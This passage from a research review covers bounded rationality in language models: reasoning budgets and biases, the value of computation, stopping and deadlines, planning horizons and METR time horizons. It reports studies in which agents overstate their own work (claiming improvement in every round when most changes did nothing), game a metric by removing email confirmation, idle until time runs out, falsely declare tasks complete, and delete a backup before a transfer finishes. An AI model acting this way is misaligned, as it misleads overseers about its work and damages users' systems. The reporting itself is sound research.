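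Kraishan requested reasoning budgets of 0, 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens and also logged how many tokens the models used, which often differed from the request. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 tokens with a budget of 1,024 and only 620 with a budget of 8,192. GPT-5.1 averaged about 117 at every budget above zero. DeepSeek-R1 and the reasoning version of Qwen3 couldn't turn reasoning off and averaged between 1,074 and 1,617 tokens whatever the budget. An experimenter who recorded only the requested budgets would have wrongly concluded that the amount of reasoning varied widely in all four models.

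No model's bias reliably fell as it used more tokens. On average, models that reasoned had shifts 0.031 larger than comparable models that did not, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.010 to 0.074. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the comparison is between the same model with reasoning on and off, which rules out other differences between models. Reasoning is unlikely to have a large overall benefit, at least over the lengths tested, because the low end of the interval is a reduction of only 0.010, while shifts in most of the model families averaged between 0.24 and 0.30.

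Anchoring was the only bias that shifted the models' answers in the same direction as people's, with an average shift of 0.163. The framing effect was reliably reversed, at −0.336, so the models had not simply copied the human error. Kraishan suggests that training models to give "rational" answers may have made them overcorrect, but the experiment did not test this.

Telling the models to restate every number in the prompt before answering reduced anchoring in all five scenarios that tested it. The reduction was only 0.015, about a tenth of the effect, and with five scenarios it could be chance. The other results for single biases are also limited by the small number of scenarios. The models averaged no more than about 3,400 tokens on any scenario, so the experiment did not test much longer reasoning.

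Knipper and colleagues did find less framing bias in reasoning models. The version of DeepSeek-R1 built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model avoided the biased answer in 71 per cent of framing questions, compared with 42 per cent for the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. The reasoning model did worse than the ordinary one on availability, confirmation and representativeness. The two studies can both be right about framing, because Knipper and colleagues counted only errors in the same direction as human errors, so a model that overcorrects would look unbiased.

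Reasoning can even make a bias worse. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates position bias, a preference for an option because of its place in the list, in four small models. Zero means no preference. When Llama 3.1 8B explained its reasoning before choosing, its estimate rose from 0.17 to 2.63. Two other models also showed large increases, and Qwen 3 8B went from 0.31 to −1.14, switching to favour the opposite position. Reasoning also generally made the models' choices less random, which may have magnified preferences they already had but would not explain Qwen's reversal.

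One reason more thinking may fail is that it starts from a first guess. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wan, Jia and Li, 2025) measured a model's existing beliefs by the probabilities it gives its answers when it responds directly. These beliefs skewed the reasoning the model then wrote and affected how it used that reasoning to reach a final answer. The earlier calculation in which eleven samples beat one assumed that the samples were independent. If all eleven start from the same first guess, they may be little better than one.

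### Errors that reasoning does remove

Extra computation helps on other problems. Hu, Roshan and Varma (2026), in *Are More Tokens Rational?*, gave DeepSeek and Qwen models 3,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle had between 3 and 16 variables and a record of trials showing which variables were on and the outcome. Two of the variables determined the outcome by a known rule, and the model had to find them. When models had to answer at once, their accuracy collapsed after only a small increase in the number of variables, while DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length, stayed nearly perfect.

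Hu and colleagues asked whether models also choose their method of reasoning as resource-rational agents would. A model can check every pair of variables against all the trials, or go through the trials one by one and cross out the pairs that don't fit. Crossing out requires keeping track of the remaining pairs, so it is worthwhile only if each trial eliminates many.

Sixteen variables make 120 pairs. Suppose that eight variables are on in a trial where the outcome occurs. Only the 28 pairs among those eight remain possible if the rule requires both variables to be on, but 64 pairs remain possible if it requires exactly one. The models switched toward crossing out pairs as the number of variables grew, but less so under the exactly-one rule. The Qwen models hardly ever crossed out pairs under that rule.

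This is roughly the pattern that resource rationality predicts, and it appeared although no explicit reward had taught the models to use less computation. But Hu and colleagues did not measure how much computation either method takes, so they can't show that the models switched at the best point. The models also wrote longer reasoning for larger puzzles, but almost any procedure takes more steps when it has more data. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the models may instead write at length because they have trouble keeping track of intermediate results without writing them down.

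Each pair that a model correctly rules out in the puzzles brings it closer to the answer, but in the anchoring scenarios a model can write hundreds of words about a sales figure without ever discounting the number that is biasing its estimate.

*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of 32 biases, gives more direct evidence on learned biases. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, and finetuning is the later stage that teaches it to follow instructions. The researchers finetuned each pretrained model several times, changing only the random settings, to measure how much the biases varied by chance. They then separated the influence of the finetuning data from that of pretraining. They concluded that the biases come mainly from pretraining and that finetuning plays a smaller part in shifting them.

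### Whether reading in order makes bias unavoidable

A bias that survives extra reasoning could also come from how the model is built. Wu, Guo and Yiu (2026) argue in *Bias by Necessity* that some order biases are mathematically unavoidable in models that process text in sequence. Their argument concerns attention, the mechanism by which each token draws information from other tokens according to numerical weights. Most models that generate text use causal masking, which lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens.

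Suppose that a text has three tokens and each attends equally to itself and any tokens before it. The first token receives a weight of 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second and 1/3 from the third, for a total of 1.83. The second receives a total of 0.83 and the third 0.33. Wu and colleagues call this total "positional privilege" and argue that it gives early information a built-in advantage.

Their first theorem has three premises: attention weights are never negative and at least one token attends to an earlier one; the model uses causal masking; and its output depends on the position of tokens as well as their content. It follows that reversing some input will change the output, but the third premise is already close to this conclusion. The theorem also gives no size or direction for the effect, so it does not prove that early information has more influence than later information.

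The premises also do not guarantee that earlier tokens receive more attention. If the second token attends only to itself and the third attends only to the second, the second receives a total attention of 2 and the first receives only 1. A model answers after it has read the whole prompt, so causal masking hides none of it at that point.

According to the second theorem, an answer must carry some information about any anchor that comes before the question. This is true only if the model uses what it attends to, and later stages of the network could discard that information. Even if the information survives, the answer could have moved away from the anchor rather than toward it. Wu and colleagues estimate the minimum for a typical model at 3.2 nats (a nat is a unit of information). But when there are only two possible anchors, high and low, as in a typical anchoring experiment, no answer can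 carry more than 0.69 nats about which one appeared.

The third theorem concerns the computation needed to remove order effects. Averaging a model's answers over every order of its inputs removes these effects exactly, but ten items have 3.6 million orders. Wu and colleagues note that averaging over a random sample of orders gets close with much less computation. Having a program sort the items alphabetically before the model reads them takes even less, and makes the order in which a user typed them irrelevant, though the model might then favour items near the start of the alphabet.

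The experiments are more persuasive than the theorems. Wu and colleagues placed an anchor in one of eight sentence positions and tested 12 models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3. The results best fitted a curve in which the anchor's effect fades at later positions. In a study of 289 people, estimates moved 51 per cent of the way from the anchor to the truth when the anchor came before the background information, and 68 per cent when it came after. In a second study, of 175 people, early anchors had a larger advantage over late ones in swaying estimates when participants had to remember a six-digit number instead of a two-digit one, which suggests that limited memory is part of the cause in people.

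Order effects may therefore be common but not inevitable. Wu and colleagues exempt models whose tokens can attend in both directions, and expect that some other designs may behave differently. Someone who uses a language model to pick the better of two essays can check for order effects by asking twice, with the essays swapped the second time.

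## Misjudging how much effort a task needs

More reasoning solved the logic puzzles but did little to reduce anchoring, so an agent that can think for longer also has to judge when doing so is worthwhile. The courier, for example, has to decide whether to compare a fifth route on her map or start driving.

### The value of one more computation

Around 1990 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald proposed that an agent should keep computing while some computation has a positive value, and act when none does. *Learning to select computations* (2017) describes this value as the expected improvement in the agent's decision if it performs the computation and then continues optimally, minus a penalty for the computing.

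The formula is simplest for an agent that will act straight after the computation:

$$\text{VOC}(c, b) = \mathbb{E}_{b'}\Big[\max_a U(a \mid b')\Big] - \max_a U(a \mid b) - \text{cost}(c)$$

Here $b$ is what the agent believes now, $b'$ is what it will believe after computation $c$, and $U(a \mid b)$ is the utility it expects from action $a$ given those beliefs. The first term is an average over the possible results of the computation.

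Suppose the courier knows that the main road takes 60 minutes. The river road takes either 40 or 90, with equal probability, so it averages 65 and she would choose the main road. She could work out which figure is right by spending three minutes with the map. Half the time she would find that the river road takes 40 minutes and switch to it, so her average drive would fall to 50 minutes. The calculation saves an average of ten minutes of driving and takes three, so its value is seven minutes. If it took twelve minutes, its value would be minus two, and she should take the main road without calculating. The calculation would also waste time if the river road took either 65 or 90 minutes, because she would choose the main road in both cases.

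### Why an agent cannot follow the rule exactly

In *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, Russell and Wefald used the simplified formula to choose which positions a game-playing program should examine. The formula values each computation as if it were the last. They showed that this assumption is "untenable in general".

In the earlier example of mental samples, a second sample on its own never improves the choice, so the simplified formula gives it a negative value however little effort it takes. The agent stops after one sample, even when samples take so little effort that taking eleven would be best.

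To avoid this mistake, the agent would have to consider whole sequences of computations and estimate what each might reveal, and the number of sequences rises steeply with their length. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that an agent can reason optimally at one level only by doing much more computation at the level above, where it decides what to compute. A good reasoner may even do better without that higher level, because it would reach the same answer with less work.

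In *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, Horvitz and Breese (1990) asked how an agent should divide its time between planning its reasoning and carrying it out. For example, the more time a courier spends deciding which routes to compare, the less time is left to compare them.

Rough estimates can still be useful. Russell and Wefald's program used the simplified formula to play Othello. It soundly beat a standard search program that evaluated positions the same way, and it examined significantly fewer positions. But an agent's rough estimates will sometimes be too high or too low.

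### Stopping too early and continuing too long

An agent stops prematurely if it acts or gives up while further work would still be worth the time and computation, and it deliberates too long if it continues when no further work would be. A bad result alone doesn't prove either error, since an agent can stop at the right time and be unlucky.

*InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) gave language-model agents research tasks that involved training other models, and describes a clear case of an agent stopping too early. With about 21 hours left, the agent started a training run that needed about 10. It wrote that training was "progressing very slow" and that its time was limited, then ended the run to try something simpler, and got a worse result. It could have let the run finish and still had about 11 hours left. The researchers chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show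 how often agents stop too early.

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026) describes agents that deliberated for too long. Pairs of agents had four, five or six minutes to negotiate a job offer. With reasoning turned off, the small model Qwen3-8B reached a deal in 31 per cent of negotiations. With reasoning on, it wrote about 2,500 tokens of reasoning before each message, ran out of time after a few turns and reached a deal in at most 3 per cent, even with a countdown.

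Agents that reasoned briefly also let the time run out. Two copies of the GPT-5.1 model then used in ChatGPT reached a deal in only 4 per cent of 300 negotiations when they were told just the total time. When each message also stated the seconds remaining, they reached a deal in 32 per cent. They made about equally generous offers in both conditions, but accepted offers far more often when they could see the countdown. The model was able to negotiate, since it reached a deal in at least 98 per cent of negotiations when the limit was a number of messages instead of minutes.

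Not knowing how much time was left was only part of the agents' problem. Agents that were reminded to act urgently, but not told the time left, made even more deals than those given the countdown. Telling agents to keep track of time themselves raised GPT-5.1's deal rate from 2 to 36 per cent, but GPT-5-mini's fell from 16 to 14 per cent.

### Training a model to finish on time

*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models shorten their reasoning when they have less time. Each model was given a timer and three quarters of the time it normally took on a question. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, Qwen3-8B finished on time in 30 per cent of cases, and GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 each did so in 33 per cent. The Qwen models also wrote only slightly more when they had extra time.

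The researchers then trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples that met their deadlines, and then used reinforcement learning. Late answers received no reward, wrong answers given on time received a small one, and correct answers given on time received a larger one. The trained model finished 53 per cent of the AIME problems on time, but its share of correct answers rose only from 27 to 33 per cent, so most of the additional on-time answers were wrong. On MATH, an easier set of problems, the share finished on time rose by 8 percentage points and accuracy by 10.

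The reward for a right answer also included a bonus that grew with the share of the allowed time the model used. A model trained this way learns to use all its allowed time, whereas a model guided by the value of computation would stop as soon as more thought was no longer worthwhile.

### Estimating how much work remains

An agent that can foresee failure can stop early or ask for more resources. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) tested this ability in five models across four settings: solving box-pushing puzzles, searching for information, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse. Each agent first worked without a budget limit while the researchers recorded what it used. They then replayed the record to the same model, pausing after each turn to ask how much more it would need. The model could answer with a range or say the task was impossible within the budget.

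In all twenty combinations of model and setting, the models underestimated what they still needed more often than they overestimated it. On successful runs, their estimated ranges contained the true figure at best about half the time. Models that were better at the task were not reliably better at estimating. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 completed more of the searches than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but its ranges contained the true figure 23 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for Sonnet's.

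The models were also slow to predict failure. In runs that failed, they still called the task feasible more than 70 per cent of the time after using 60 per cent of the budget. Some of those answers may have been reasonable, because a run can have a fair chance at that point and fail later. Their "impossible" answers were still useful. Stopping every run at the first one would have saved between 28 and 64 per cent of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

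Finetuning raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at judging whether a box-pushing puzzle was still feasible from 26 to about 90 per cent. Its estimates improved less. Even after reinforcement learning as well, the ranges it gave contained the true figure only 47 per cent of the time.

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) found the opposite bias in three newer agents. Each agent forecast how many minutes each of 222 tasks would take, and was then timed on the tasks in separate runs. The forecasts were too high in 83 per cent of cases for GPT-5.6 Sol, 66 per cent for GPT-6 Astra and 63 per cent for Claude Fable 5.1. People, by contrast, usually underestimate how long their own tasks will take, a tendency called the planning fallacy.

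The two studies' findings are compatible. Lin and colleagues asked for estimates in the middle of a task, mostly in tokens, whereas Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked for estimates in minutes before the agent began. A language model has no internal clock, so it has to infer durations from other evidence. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked agents how long a finished task had taken, Sol was typically off by a factor of 1.07. After they removed timestamps and other clues from the record, it was off by a factor of 5.4.

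### Working for as long as the user asks

Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also told the agents how long to work, with three durations for each task, ranging from about a minute to 60 hours. Over 1,991 runs, Astra finished within 5 per cent of the requested time in 63 per cent of its runs, Sol in 39 per cent and Fable in 4 per cent. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times longer, Astra worked about 12 times longer, Sol 5 times and Fable 1.9 times. Fable mostly took as long as the task seemed to need, except on open-ended work, where the requested time affected it much more.

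An agent that finishes on time may not have used the time well. The agent rechecked earlier work in 74 of the 158 Astra runs with classifiable records, and in 14 it explicitly slept until the time was up. Extra time also rarely helped. On nearly two thirds of the tasks, the agent scored the same when asked to work for the longest time as when asked to work for the shortest.

An agent that stops when it has finished its work, despite being told to continue, may be right that more computation would add little. On other tasks, stopping early makes the result much worse. In one computer-use task, Fable stopped with a score of 36 per cent when asked to work for 15 minutes, but scored 100 per cent when asked to work for an hour.

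### When a larger budget does not help

An agent that does badly after running out of budget might have done well with a larger one. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing the cut-off. Its agents had to answer the same question about millions of items, such as whether a language model had written a document. Each agent had 10 hours and 5 million tokens. That was far too few tokens to read every item, so the agent had to build a method that used fewer, such as a program or a small trained model. Ten models attempted each of three tasks twice.

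In 21 of the 60 runs, the agent used up its tokens, although it could check its remaining budget at any time. Eight of those 21 runs ended without a complete set of answers. In 48 of the 60 runs, the agent's solution scored clearly worse than the same model did when it answered a sample of items one at a time.

The researchers then repeated the 21 runs without the cut-off. When the new results replaced the old, 47 of the 60 still scored clearly worse, so running out of tokens was evidently not the main problem. A few agents improved greatly. On detecting AI-written text, Claude Opus 5's average score rose from 0.71 to 0.93, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The instructions still stated the budget, so some agents may have limited their work to fit it.

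Some agents stopped with plenty of tokens left. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of 2.6 million items in a viewer that displayed the first 49 lines and a notice that there were more. It concluded that the file had only 49 items, answered those and declared the task complete, with about 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused.

### Mistaking stagnation for progress

Some agents work in a loop, making changes and judging the results without a person to check. If such an agent overrates its changes, another round will always look worthwhile. Park and Choi (2026) measured this in a small pilot study, *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* An agent edited a website to increase sign-ups from simulated users, whose behaviour it could not observe. Each run had six rounds, and a change stayed on the site only if an evaluator accepted it.

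The experiment compared three evaluators, with three runs each. The first was the agent's own verdict. The second was a stronger model, instructed to be critical, that read the files, the changes and its own past verdicts. The third was an outside check that accepted a change only if measured sign-ups rose.

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56 per cent of its changes produced none. When the agent itself decided whether to keep a change, it kept every one. In one run, the first three changes raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, and the agent should have stopped there. It made three more, which lowered sign-ups to 91, and described all six as improvements.

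| Evaluator | Average sign-ups at the best point | Average sign-ups at the end |
|---|---|---|
| The agent itself | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| A stronger model reading the files | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| Measured sign-ups | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The stronger model still accepted 40 per cent of the changes that did not help and rejected 38 per cent of those that did. By design, outside verification could not accept a harmful change, so the site never got worse. This protection did not depend on detailed feedback. When the agent learned only whether each change had passed, without the sign-up figures, the final average was 110. Each evaluator had only three runs, so the exact ranking could change in a larger study.

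More thinking would probably not have corrected these verdicts, because the files contained no information about how the simulated users would respond. Park and Choi checked this explanation with a second task whose requirements, such as a form and a set number of words, were visible on the page. The stronger model made no mistakes on this task, but the agent still approved every change it made, half of which achieved nothing.

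An outside check can accept a bad change if it measures the wrong thing. Sign-ups rose when the agent removed the step in which users confirm their email addresses, so a check that counts only sign-ups would accept that change. The stronger model rejected the change because it would only add unverified accounts.

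## Planning horizons that are too short

An agent can use extra computation to compare more options or to follow each option further into the future. For example, a courier who looks only one stop ahead might make a quick delivery across a river just before the bridge closes and get stuck on the other side. Comparing more routes would not help her if she judged each one only by its first stop.

### What "horizon" can mean

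Researchers use the word "horizon" for three quantities that are easy to confuse. Planning depth is how far ahead an agent looks, which for the courier was one stop. The discount factor, $\gamma$, determines how much an agent values later rewards. A reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its full value. Task length is the length of the longest job an agent can finish, which for the courier is a full day's round.

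An agent can score high on one of these and low on another. The courier plans one stop at a time, but she finishes her round and may care about the last customer as much as the first.

If an agent receives a reward of 1 at every step forever, the discounted total is

$$1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

This total is the effective horizon. With a discount factor of 0.9 it is 10 steps, and with 0.99 it is 100. Suppose an agent must choose between a reward of 10 now and a reward of 100 thirty steps away. At 0.9, the later reward is worth $100 \times 0.9^{30}$, or about 4, so the agent takes the 10. At 0.99 it is worth about 74, so the agent waits. Rewards beyond the effective horizon still carry more than a third of the total weight in both cases, so the horizon is not a sharp cut-off.

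An agent with a small planning depth can still take long-term consequences into account. A chess program stops searching at some depth and estimates how good the positions at that depth are, and a good estimate reflects what is likely to happen later. An agent that acts directly from its policy can also take an action whose benefit comes a hundred steps later, if training rewarded that action often enough.

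### The horizon effect in chess

In 1973 the computer scientist Hans Berliner described and named the horizon effect, an error that chess programs make when their search stops at a fixed depth.

Suppose a chess program looks four moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and judges the final position by adding up the values of the pieces, with a pawn worth 1 and a bishop 3. The program's bishop is trapped, and the opponent needs two moves to win it. If the program plays a quiet move, the opponent captures the bishop on the fourth move, and the program counts a loss of 3. If it offers a pawn that the opponent has to take at once, the opponent captures the bishop on the sixth move. The search ends before then, so the program counts a loss of only 1 and gives up the pawn.

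On its next turn, the program finds the bishop in danger again and offers another pawn. After two such offers, it has lost both pawns and still loses the bishop, for a total loss of 5 points instead of 3. The program scores a postponed loss the same as an avoided one, because the bishop is still on the board in the last position it examines.

Berliner also described the opposite error, in which a program takes a gain immediately when more preparation would have made it larger. Both errors are systematic deviations because the program repeatedly gives up too much to delay a loss or accepts too small a gain.

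Searching two moves deeper does not solve the problem. Two pawn offers delay the loss of the bishop until the eighth move, so a program that looks six moves ahead counts only the two pawns as lost and still gives them up. Looking eight moves ahead would solve this position, but any fixed limit fails if the program can delay a larger loss beyond it by accepting smaller ones. Programmers therefore made their programs search past the usual limit wherever a capture is pending, and stop only once the position is quiet enough for a count of the pieces to be reliable.

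### When looking less far works better

A chess program has the exact rules of the game, so deeper search usually improves its play. Most agents have to learn how their surroundings work, and small errors in what they learn grow as they plan further ahead. If each step of a forecast has a 90 per cent chance of being correct, the first ten steps are all correct only 35 per cent of the time, and the first thirty only 4 per cent.

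Nan Jiang, Alex Kulesza, Satinder Singh and Richard Lewis examined this problem in 2015 in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. Their agent builds a model of its world from $n$ observations of each action in each situation. The designer judges the agent by one discount factor, but the agent may plan with a lower one. Let $H_{\text{eval}}$ be the designer's effective horizon and $H$ the agent's. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the value that the agent loses compared with the best policy is at most

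$$R_{\max}\,(H_{\text{eval}} - H) \;+\; 2R_{\max}\,H^2 \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2\,|S|\,|A|\,|\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that are best for at least one possible model when the agent plans with $\gamma$.

The first term is the loss from planning with a shorter horizon than the designer's. If the designer uses a discount factor of 0.99 and the agent uses 0.9, this term is $90R_{\max}$. The second term is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model. It grows with the square of the agent's horizon, so lowering the agent's discount factor from 0.99 to 0.9 makes it at least a hundred times smaller. It also shrinks as the agent collects more observations. An agent with little data should therefore plan with a short horizon and lengthen it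 as its model improves.

An extreme case shows why this works. An agent with a discount factor of 0 cares only about the next reward, so errors in its model of what happens afterwards cannot affect its choices. As the discount factor rises, more policies could turn out to be the best one, and a few unlucky observations are more likely to make a bad policy look good. The dispatcher ran the same risk when predicting a new courier's speed from three stops, and did better using the company-wide average.

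The formula gives only an upper limit on the loss, so it cannot prove that a shorter horizon is better in a particular case. Jiang and colleagues ran simulations in randomly generated worlds, where the best planning horizon did get longer as the amount of data increased.

Shortening the planning horizon can therefore be a sensible response to an agent's limited knowledge. It still produces a systematic deviation, because the agent undervalues distant rewards that its designer wants. Making such an agent plan further ahead without first giving it more data would make it perform worse.

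### How people cut plans short

In 2012 Quentin Huys and colleagues studied how people simplify a plan that is too large to work through. Participants moved among six states by pressing one of two keys, and each move gained or lost a known amount of money. Some moves caused a large loss of 70, 100 or 140, depending on the group. After learning the moves, participants planned sequences of up to eight moves. Eight moves with two options each make 256 possible sequences, too many to check in a few seconds.

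Participants tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss. Suppose one route loses 70 and then gains 140, while another loses 20 and then gains 20. Someone who stops at the loss of 70 values the first route at −70 and the second at 0, so they take the second, although the first would have earned 70.

Cutting off branches differs from strongly disliking losses. A person who counts every loss double values the first route at $-140 + 140 = 0$ and the second at $-40 + 20 = -20$, so they still choose the first. Huys and colleagues fitted models of both tendencies to the choices and found that people cut off branches more than a dislike of losses would explain.

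The habit saves a lot of work, since dropping a branch at its first move removes 128 of the 256 sequences. Where large losses seldom lead to larger gains, few of those sequences would be worth considering. But participants kept doing it even when it was clearly unprofitable. They seem to have reacted to the loss itself without estimating whether it was worth thinking past it.

People can also see a whole plan but give its first step too much weight, which economists call present bias. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan, 2016) represents a task as a network of points joined by one-way links. Each link takes some effort, and the agent must get from the start to the target with as little total effort as possible. At every point, the agent overestimates the effort of the links leading out of it by a factor of $b$, where $b$ is greater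 than 1, but judges the effort of all later links correctly.

Present bias makes an agent change its mind as time passes. Ordinary discounting with a fixed $\gamma$ does not, because each step of delay shrinks the value of two future rewards in the same proportion. Suppose that present bias multiplies the perceived effort of doing a task now by $b = 2$, and that a report takes 1 unit of effort on Thursday, 1.5 on Friday and 2.25 on Saturday. On Thursday, writing it immediately feels like 2, so a person plans to write it on Friday for 1.5. On Friday, writing it feels like 3, so the person puts it off until Saturday, when it takes 2.25 units of effort instead of the 1 it would have taken on Thursday.

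Kleinberg and colleagues call such a planner naive, because she expects not to have the bias later. A sophisticated planner has the same bias but predicts it. On Thursday she realizes that if she waits until Friday, she will then wait until Saturday. She therefore compares 2 for writing the report that day with 2.25 for writing it on Saturday, and writes it right away.

If the naive planner could postpone the report for ten days, with the effort required growing by half each day, she would spend about 58 times as much effort as necessary. In general, her effort can grow exponentially with the size of the task. A sophisticated planner never spends more than $b$ times the minimum effort on any task.

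Foresight can hurt an agent that is collecting a reward instead of doing an unpleasant task. Suppose the same numbers are now the value of a treat on each of the three days. The naive planner waits on Thursday, because 2.25 on Saturday looks better than Thursday's treat, which feels like 2. On Friday the treat feels like 3, so she takes it and gets 1.5. The sophisticated planner foresees on Thursday that she would give in on Friday. She compares 2 now with 1.5 then, so she takes the treat at once and gets only 1. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that naive planners always collect at least $1/b$ of the best possible reward, while sophisticated planners can collect an exponentially small share of it.

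Limited computation does not fully explain present bias. The naive planner has a poor model of herself, but a sophisticated planner who works everything out correctly still favours the present, and more computation would not change that. Removing some of her options can help, as when she locks money into a savings plan.

### Language models that commit too early

A language-model agent usually chooses one action, observes the result and chooses again. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* that this makes the agent judge each action by how good it looks at the moment. They tested the idea on questions that an agent answers by following links in a database of facts. For example, to find where a film's director was born, the agent follows a link from the film to the director, then another to the director's birthplace. Each question came with a part of the database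 that contained a correct path, so missing information could not explain a failure.

The researchers compared four ways of choosing the next link. The single-step method takes the link with the best immediate score. Beam search keeps several partial paths but ranks them by the same immediate scores. Lookahead simulates a short continuation of each option before choosing. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulates paths three steps deep, has a language model compare whole paths, and uses the results to revise its estimate of the first step. It then takes only that step and plans again.

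Some first steps were traps, which scored well immediately but led away from the answer. The table shows how often each method chose a trap, how often it recovered after its first error, and its average accuracy on the hardest of three sets of questions.

| Method | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single step | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
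| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

Beam search used more computation than the single-step method and chose traps more often. Keeping more candidates does not help an agent avoid traps if it ranks them by a short-sighted score. In a further test, the methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, and all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap.

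Looking ahead partly made up for a smaller model. On an easier set of questions, Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE answered 85.6 per cent correctly, compared with 78.3 per cent for the much larger GPT-4o choosing one step at a time. On the hardest set the two were level at about 58 per cent. (These figures come from one of the two agent programs that the researchers used.)

Wang, Wu and colleagues also prove that choosing each step by its immediate score can be arbitrarily bad. In their proof, the entire reward comes after the step with the lower score. Looking one step ahead is enough to find the reward in some such worlds, but it fails if the reward is one step further away. Searching to any fixed depth has the same weakness, as Berliner's chess programs did.

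The paper's evidence does not fully support its title. The proofs concern agents that rank steps by immediate scores, and the researchers treat reasoning in language models as a case of this. But a model can write out the consequences of several actions in its reasoning before it picks one, and training can encourage it to do so. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, a basic agent succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time and FLARE 77.8 per cent. An agent trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4 per cent without a separate search. The language models in the main experiments, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o, date from 2024, so current models may fall into fewer traps.

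### Where long tasks break down

If agents are short-sighted, they should do worse on longer tasks. Testing this requires a measure of task length that doesn't depend on the agent, since an agent can take fifty actions on a simple job by repeatedly failing at the same step. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) uses the smallest number of actions that would complete the task. For example, finding and buying wireless headphones for less than $200 takes at least eight actions.

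Researchers lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks into one, and collected more than 3,100 attempts by GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. The tasks involved websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. As subtasks were added, success dropped sharply past a certain point rather than falling by the same amount each time. That point came very early for websites and later for operating systems and databases. The robot tasks became much harder after even a small extension.

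An agent's success rate can fall as tasks get longer even if it weighs every consequence perfectly, so the fall alone does not show that its planning horizon is too short. An agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time, and cannot undo mistakes, completes eight steps 66 per cent of the time and fifty steps only 8 per cent of the time. Combining independent tasks has the same effect. An agent that completes each of four tasks 80 per cent of the time completes all four only 41 per cent of the time.

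The failed attempts are better evidence. Wang, Bai and colleagues had a language model sort them into seven categories. They attribute 72.5 per cent of the failures to problems that arise while the agent works, such as misread instructions, bad plans and early mistakes that later steps build on, and the other 27.5 per cent to limits of the agent's design, including lost memory and false assumptions. The sorting seems fairly reliable, since agreement between the model's labels and a human expert's on a sample of 40 failures scored 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

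Planning errors made up a substantial part of the failures. In one of the paper's examples, an agent moving a database deletes the backup before the transfer is complete, so it cannot recover when the transfer fails. Deleting the backup does harm only if a later step goes wrong, so this looks like horizon truncation. But the category also includes agents that pick the wrong action or do things in the wrong order, so its size does not show how many failures came from planning too few steps ahead.

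In *ODYSSEYARENA*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) reached a different diagnosis using tasks whose rules the agent has to discover. In one, the agent must switch on every light in a network within 200 steps, but each switch may affect other lights according to hidden rules. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, the best of more than 15 models, succeeded in 44 per cent of attempts, compared with 82 per cent for people. When given the rules, leading models succeeded almost every time.

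The researchers then read 47 of Gemini's failed attempts and often found more than one fault in the same attempt. Gemini explored poorly in 38, had trouble using earlier information in 27, and repeated actions that had already failed in 13. It showed an inability to plan in only 2.

The low figure for planning is good evidence that an agent that can plan can still fail at long tasks. It is weaker evidence that the agent gives enough weight to the future. Xu and colleagues describe the exploration failures as settling too early on a mediocre strategy without systematically testing alternatives. Testing a switch uses up a move now and helps only later, so an agent with too short a horizon would also test too little. An agent that valued the information but did not know which tests would provide it would behave the same way.

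### What METR's time horizons measure

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, produces the best-known figures for how long a task AI can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced its measure, the 50 per cent time horizon. The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and found the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. A model with a time horizon of two hours has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours.

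Time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Claude Opus 4.5 reached about five hours, and Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, reached about 12. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were still improving rapidly but becoming harder to measure.

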